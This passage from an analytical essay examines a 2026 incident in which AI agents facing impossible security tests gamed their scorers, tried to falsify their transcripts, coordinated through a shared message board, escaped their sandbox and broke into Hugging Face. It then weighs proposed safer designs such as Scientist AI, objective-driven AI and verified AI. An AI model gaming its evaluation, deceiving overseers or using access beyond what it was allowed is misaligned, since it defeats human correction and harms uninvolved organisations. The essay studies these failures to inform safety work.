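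This account predicts much of what happened, including that agents would cheat when honest work could not succeed, tamper with whatever they thought would be scored, and do more of both when they had more time. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. Bengio also expects agents with overlapping goals to coordinate. Agents with different impossible tasks shared a need for a general way to fool the scorer, and they divided up the work of finding one.

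The mistake about the scorer is good evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal. They held back the flag because they expected it to fail, and chose new actions to suit that belief. If they had only been repeating a trick that training had rewarded, they might have handed in the flag as soon as they had it. One of the main coordinators also lost interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no sign that its systems were connected to the test. This behaviour was much more flexible than that of the CoinRun agent, which kept running right when the coin was somewhere else.

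Bengio's account fits less well with the agents that risked their own tasks to help the others. Some deliberately broke the program they were supposed to attack, or crashed their own runs, to find out what would happen, although they could gain nothing from it. Many believed they had already failed, because the correct flag appeared in their transcripts, so they had little to lose. One with a lot of working time left reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Others weighed the risk and kept to their own tasks. The agent that first suggested leaving a script to report on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before finishing, because a fault might have made the agent fail.

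A tendency to help other agents, learned from the official collaboration tool, may explain the sacrifices better than a calculation about reward. Imitation of people could also have contributed. One reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining time but that it should go ahead out of fairness, which is how a member of a human team might talk. The imitation part of Bengio's explanation is hard to test because human writing contains examples of almost any motive, so it would have fitted just as well if the agents had refused to help each other.

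The record also supports only part of the usual argument about instrumental convergence. As the argument predicts, the agents collected login details and computing resources that might be useful later. But the argument also predicts self-preservation, and some agents accepted the permanent end of their runs. That is still consistent with the argument if those runs had no remaining chance of success.

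### LeCun's and Kaplan's explanations

Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, told *Fortune* on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

He is right that better security would probably have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and leaving each other messages. They decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI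 fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its security tests on 7 July. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

LeCun's explanation, that the sandbox was leaky, covers how the agents got out but not why they tried. On 8 May, an agent in training needed files from the internet for a spreadsheet task, and the sandbox blocked it. The agent tried to break through a shared internal service and failed, but the attempt was much like the later ones. LeCun's explanation also doesn't cover why such attempts became more common during training, or why agents tried to falsify their transcripts.

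If "asked" refers to their instructions, the agents plainly did not do what they were asked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But if OpenAI in effect asked for a passing score, the agents did try to deliver one by every means they could find, and LeCun's "did what they were asked" and Bengio's "optimised for a goal" describe the same behaviour. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is compatible with Bengio's explanation, which doesn't require the agent to have had that aim. The two men still disagree about the remedy, as LeCun would build better sandboxes and Bengio would change the training.

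Bengio calls it a dangerous myth that these incidents are only a matter of cybersecurity. In a newspaper article published in Arabic in *Al Bayan*, he accepts that stronger defences are necessary but argues that they will never be perfect, partly because the people who run them can be persuaded, bribed or blackmailed. If models keep improving but their goals do not, he says, developers will always be reacting to the latest attack. This is a reasonable argument about the future, but it doesn't show that the defences of July 2026 were anywhere near as good as they could have been.

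Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and author who teaches at Stanford, takes a view closer to LeCun's. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he blamed the break-in on "incompetence and negligence" and called it a total failure of the test environment. He compared OpenAI to a toymaker that had not realised a child could choke on its product. He also objected to describing the agents as a crowd of conspirators, because OpenAI had run one program many times in parallel.

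Two models took part, and agents with different tasks assigned each other work, argued and sometimes got in each other's way. But Kaplan has a point about the numbers. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack joined in, but they didn't make hundreds of separate decisions, because nearly all of them had the same weights and they were reading each other's messages. They were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started.

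His point is not very reassuring, though, because if hundreds of agents are copies of one program, a fault in one is probably in all of them. Sohl-Dickstein had hoped that random errors would keep copies from sharing one wrong goal, but these copies shared an aim, and the message board let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others.

The same problem affects the most encouraging result in OpenAI's report. In early experiments, the model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. This supports LeCun's emphasis on how people set the system up, and suggests that training had not given the model a fixed aim that it would pursue regardless of its instructions. But if the rate fell, hypothetically, from 10% of runs to 0.1%, 30 out of 30,000 agents would still try, and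 the others could use whatever they found.

Kaplan denies that the incident shows any existential risk, and puts the danger of AI wiping out humanity on a par with that of an alien landing. The incident alone certainly does not show such a risk. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often thought about how to evade automatic checks but only rarely, and weakly, about how to hide from people, which a system planning to take power would have to do. Most of the agents had already stopped running when Hugging Face shut out the rest, so the attack was already winding down. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

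The incident shows that a narrow task is not enough to make an agent safe. Unlike AlphaZero, the agents in ExploitGym could run commands on a computer, so their task did not limit what they could do. The goal of getting a passing score was enough, even without a desire for power, to lead them to attack a company that had nothing to do with OpenAI's test.

Nobody can read a neural network's weights, but that is harder to blame, because the agents wrote openly about cheating in plain text. OpenAI's staff had missed it, and found the pattern in training once they looked. A network did make the attack possible by supplying the knowledge of software and the ability to work out new methods. GenProg, which had no network, could game a test only if it found the right edit by chance.

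### What a comparison would show

Neither report compares these agents with agents that had no reinforcement learning. To make that comparison, developers could train two copies of one pretrained network, the first by reinforcement learning, as they do now, and the second only to imitate records of people using computers honestly. Both would get the same impossible tasks, instructions and amount of time. The researchers should count attempts to escape the sandbox as well as successes, since a less skilled agent would fail more often whatever its goals.

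If the imitating agent usually reported that the task was impossible and stopped, Bengio's main claim would look right. If it tried to escape the sandbox as often as the other agent, the cause would more likely be the goals it had picked up from human writing, or the situation itself. LeCun's explanation doesn't clearly predict either result, because a poorly secured sandbox would be equally easy for both agents to escape.

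A third copy would help to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of badly designed rewards. Developers would also train it by reinforcement learning, but on tasks where cheating never earned a reward and saying that a task was impossible could earn one. Bengio's article calls misaligned goals an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. If the third copy rarely cheated, that claim would be too strong, and developers might be able to keep using reinforcement learning and fix the rewards. OpenAI's examples can't separate the two causes, because in all of them training had rewarded the misbehaviour.

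The experiment would be hard to do well. An agent trained only by imitation might be too weak to notice a way out. Developers could make it stronger by training it to imitate the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train smaller models, but the agent might then copy the cheating along with the skill.

METR has called for investigations that could answer part of the question without a new experiment. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators and OpenAI had agreed that the August inquiry would not cover whether training caused the misbehaviour, so OpenAI has published the only account of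 how training produced these agents.

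## Three proposed designs, each removing a different suspected cause

Some researchers would go further than changing the rewards and build a different kind of system. Their designs differ because each removes or constrains what its designers blame for the danger. Bengio, who traced the July break-in to reinforcement learning, would build a neural network without goals. LeCun, who blamed the leaky sandbox, would build a system whose goals people write down. Supporters of verified and neurosymbolic designs distrust the network itself, and would check its work or replace parts of it with rules and proofs that people can inspect.

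| Design | Neural network | Goal | Source of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Yes | None inside the network | Training that never rewards the effects of an answer |
| Objective-driven AI | Yes | Written by people | Limits built into the planning |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Allowed, but checked | Allowed, within limits | A proof about the system's effects |

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the design. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back 0.05. A network called the Predictor produces these numbers and never chooses an action.

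A language model also produces probabilities, but of the next word. If its training text is full of old cigarette adverts, it learns to write like them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by relabelling the data before training. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would go in as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said it. An advert might become "a tobacco company said in 1950 that smoking is harmless", and whether smoking is harmless would be an unknown for the network to estimate.

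The network's target is the probability that Bayes' rule gives for each statement. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it starts at 50% for "smoking is harmless". The company had a 90% chance of making its claim if the claim were true and an 80% chance if it were false, so the advert raises the estimate only to 53%. A study then finds extra cancers among smokers. That result had a 5% chance if smoking is harmless and a 90% chance if it isn't, so the estimate falls to 6%. Nobody could do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so training would teach the network to approximate it.

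Developers must also train the Predictor without regard to the consequences of its answers. LawZero compares the Predictor to a footballer on Brazil's team who has to forecast the World Cup. The player could make sure he was right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A network could learn to do the same if developers rewarded it when its published forecasts came true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data, and would not let developers choose between versions based on what happened after their release.

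The Predictor could still forecast the effects of an answer. Before releasing one, a guardrail in the surrounding software would use those forecasts to check how much the release would raise the chance of an outcome that the designers had listed as harmful. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that giving the user that answer would lead to harm, so the software withholds it.

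Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised networks are grouped by similar loss, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

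They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but nobody has measured R or C, and a network's errors are often related. In the emergent misalignment experiments, strengthening one internal feature made GPT-4o's answers worse on many subjects at once. A feature that made the Predictor underestimate danger in general could cause thousands of errors together. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of R could fail if harmful errors coincide with differences that are common among networks with similar loss. However,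 the misaligned models had learned to imitate harmful answers, whereas a Predictor would treat such answers only as records of what somebody wrote. Experiments on a small Predictor could help settle whether its errors would be related in this way.

LawZero does not seem to have a complete Predictor to test. The 2026 paper sets out what the relabelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. LawZero's research page describes theoretical work and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing power. LawZero may need a lot more, because Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist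 launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

The main objection is that predictions are easy to turn into actions. A few lines of code could list possible actions, query the Predictor for how likely each is to achieve some aim, carry out the most promising one and repeat. If 1,024 actions lead to different outcomes, picking the best is 10 bits of optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure, and the loop would do this at every step.

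Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would then be in code that people can read, and that the guardrail could veto any action. This is an improvement on an agent whose goal nobody chose. But their guarantee doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor or people who misuse it, and someone with bad intentions could remove the guardrail.

A well-meaning user's loop could also defeat the guardrail. The theorem is about how often training produces a Predictor with dangerous errors. But a loop that considers millions of plans would tend to pick out any whose harm the Predictor underestimates. The program that beat KataGo found KataGo's weaknesses in much the same way. Small risks can also add up. The guardrail measures the change in the log-odds of harm, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of harm. Suppose each action raises this by 0.05, which is too little to trigger a veto. If the effects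 add, 100 such actions would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real system would need a way to limit the total.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun doesn't think goals are the problem. He told an audience at Harvard that objectives also drive the behaviour of people and animals (LeCun, 2024). He wants AI systems to have explicit objectives and to work out how to meet them by planning with a world model. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (quoted in Brown University, 2026).

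If f is the world model, s₀ the current state and a₁ to a_T a sequence of actions, each predicted state is s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t). The planner looks for the actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task(s_T) + guardrail(s₁) + … + guardrail(s_T)

The task term measures how far the final state is from what the user wanted, and the guardrail terms add a penalty for any state that people have ruled out. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup in 10 seconds by passing close to a child, or in 14 seconds by going round. If each second adds 1 to the total and going near a person adds 100, the totals are 110 and 14, so the robot goes round. If going near a person added only 3, the short route would total 13 and the robot would take it. LeCun wants guardrails that the system can't trade away like this. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he proposes hard-wiring them so that the system "by construction" cannot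 produce an output that breaks them.

*Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on a talk LeCun gave in 2023, says that this optimisation happens when the system runs, not during training. That removes the cause of the CoinRun agent's mistake, because the system would not have to learn its goal from examples, though its world model would still have to recognise a coin.

LeCun considers language models intrinsically unsafe, according to an interview summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation. His objection seems to be that they have no built-in limits on what they can produce. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are controllable and safe by design, unlike language models, whose safety depends on fine-tuning. The emergent misalignment experiments support him on this point, since a little more fine-tuning undid GPT-4o's good behaviour.

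He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of going wrong, all n tokens of an answer are right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, a 2,000-token answer has about a 14% chance of containing no errors. This argument is much less convincing now, because it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and R1-Zero learned to check its own work and became more accurate as its answers grew longer.

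Calling language models "intrinsically" unsafe also goes too far. Developers can set hard limits on a model's actions by having ordinary software check each command before it runs. Like LeCun's guardrails, these limits are only as good as the rules behind them.

The objection to any written objective is that a system can satisfy it in a way nobody wanted, as GenProg did by deleting the files that contained the correct answers. If the robot's guardrail counts a person only when the camera has recognised one, it adds no penalty for a route through a dark corridor, even if a child is standing there. The planner can also exploit errors in the world model, since a plan may score well only because the prediction is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety. Errors can also come from the system's observations,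 its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans, and they can persist when it updates itself.

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is not as hard as people make out, because it resembles designing laws for people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* to argue the opposite, since people work hard to obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The comparison does help LeCun in one way, because engineers can edit a written cost function after it fails, just as legislators can close a loophole after somebody has used it. Engineers can't do this with a goal spread across a network's weights. But editing the cost function works only if the first failure is small enough to survive and the system allows the edit. Instrumental convergence suggests that a capable planner might resist it.

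The planning half of the proposal already works on a small scale. In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up an object and move it. The goal in these tests was a photograph of the desired result, so the tests provide little evidence about whether anyone can write "don't hurt people" as a cost function.

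### Verified and neurosymbolic designs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Bengio co-wrote, instead starts from the demand that AI systems have quantitative safety guarantees. This requires a world model that describes the system's possible effects, a safety specification that defines what the system must or must not do, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a strict proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

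A train provides a simple example. The specification is that the train must never enter an occupied section of track. The world model is that a train moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it by at least b, stops within a distance of

v² ÷ (2b)

At 20 metres per second, with b equal to 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 200 metres. A simple program could apply the brakes whenever the distance to the occupied section fell to 200 metres plus a safety margin. A verifier could then prove that the train always stops in time, even if a neural network that nobody understands is driving it. But if wet leaves halve the braking force, the train needs 400 metres. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it assumes twice the braking force the train now has. For this reason, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that the world model overestimate possible effects where feasible,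 for instance by assuming wet leaves all year.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long blamed AI's failures on neural networks, which he thinks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying rules to unfamiliar cases. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with programs that represent facts and rules explicitly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, is an example. A network proposes the steps of a mathematical proof, and a separate program called Lean accepts only valid ones. Mathematicians can trust the result without understanding the network, provided that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant.

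Neurosymbolic methods can improve a system's reasoning without making it safer. Marcus has argued that language models which write and run code are already partly neurosymbolic. By that standard, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also partly neurosymbolic, and their ability to run code made them more dangerous.

Nobody knows how to define serious harm to people in terms that a verifier could check, whereas mathematicians can state a theorem exactly. Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrail also depends on a description of harm, concede in their 2026 paper that a definition that could "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that their own description need not be perfect, because training never optimises the Predictor against it. That argument doesn't apply when the description is used to constrain a powerful planner.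 Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong proofs about the physical world would also need far better models and measurements than anyone is likely to have soon.

The best answer is to specify less. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the world model doesn't have to be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and how people will use the system. A proof that an insulin pump never exceeds a certain dose doesn't need a theory of harm. This approach is convincing for pumps and trains, but it works by keeping the job narrow, much as the rules of chess confine AlphaZero. An agent that can send emails and run commands on the internet affects people and organisations that no existing model describes well enough for a proof.

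*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes extending the method to less predictable settings. Its agents would learn a predictive model from experience while building a simpler symbolic version that a program can verify. They would also measure how far the two models differ, and correct their behaviour when it departs from the specification. The paper cites early results on parts of this, but describes the whole as a vision.

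### Whether a very capable system can lack goals

LeCun's design and the verified designs can include a goal, but Bengio's Scientist AI depends on removing it. Whether a system without goals can be very capable therefore matters most for Bengio's proposal.

Nate Soares argued in a 2023 essay that success at long tasks goes together with wanting things. Suppose an AI has to get a factory built, but the city refuses a permit, a supplier goes bankrupt and the ground turns out to be too soft. Nobody can list all such problems in advance, so a system that finishes anyway must keep finding new routes to the same result. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes what the system does, not what it feels or how it works inside. He claimed that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact. He did not claim that the AI would want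 what its developers had asked for.

Events since then fit his argument. METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete rose from minutes to many hours, and in July 2026 agents given impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. But developers produced much of this ability by rewarding models for finishing tasks. The same training could have caused both the ability and the persistence, so their appearing together does not show that one requires the other.

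Soares's argument also applies to whole systems. A Predictor inside a loop could get the factory built, and the combination would keep working towards the factory as he describes, although the Predictor alone would not. Soares and Bengio could therefore both be right. The system as a whole would still need a goal, but the goal could be in code that people wrote.

Gwern argued in 2016 that people will turn tools into agents even if tools are possible. By a tool he meant a system that only gives answers and leaves the decisions to people. One reason is that having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. The other is that agents should be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on.

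The economic prediction has held up well. GPT-3 was a tool in this sense, and within a few years the leading companies were training its successors to use computers and finish long tasks without help. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games, overtook a network of the same design that had learned to imitate human experts. Reinforcement learning also made R1-Zero much better at mathematics, but a lot of the underlying ability seems to have come from pretraining, in which the model chose nothing.

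Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can gather information without its network having a goal. Ordinary software could search databases or run simulations for the Predictor. If a learned component chose the searches, a search would count as a success only if it improved the Predictor's estimates. This could capture some of the advantage Gwern describes. They leave the design of a full agent for later work, so nobody knows how much slower or weaker it would be than an agent trained directly on results. If the gap were large, companies would have a strong reason to train agents directly on results instead.

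The engineer Eric Drexler argued for tools in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stopping. To develop a drug, one service might suggest molecules, another might predict side effects and a third might plan the trials, with people choosing among the results. He thought the services together could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Drexler accepted that people could also build general agents with long-term goals, but he thought they would not need to.

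AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is good evidence for Drexler's view. It transformed a difficult field of science without acting in the world. But his picture of many specialised services doesn't fit how the industry has developed since. A single language model now translates, writes software and plans experiments, because training on all of these together works better than he might have expected. Developers can still give such a model one bounded task at a time, but it has all its other abilities during each task.

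The July break-in happened under a version of this arrangement, in which each agent had a single task and was supposed to work alone. Drexler had argued that people can prevent AI systems from colluding by using systems that differ in design and knowledge and by restricting communication between them. OpenAI's sandbox failed to restrict communication, and nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model, so the incident is weak evidence against his proposal.
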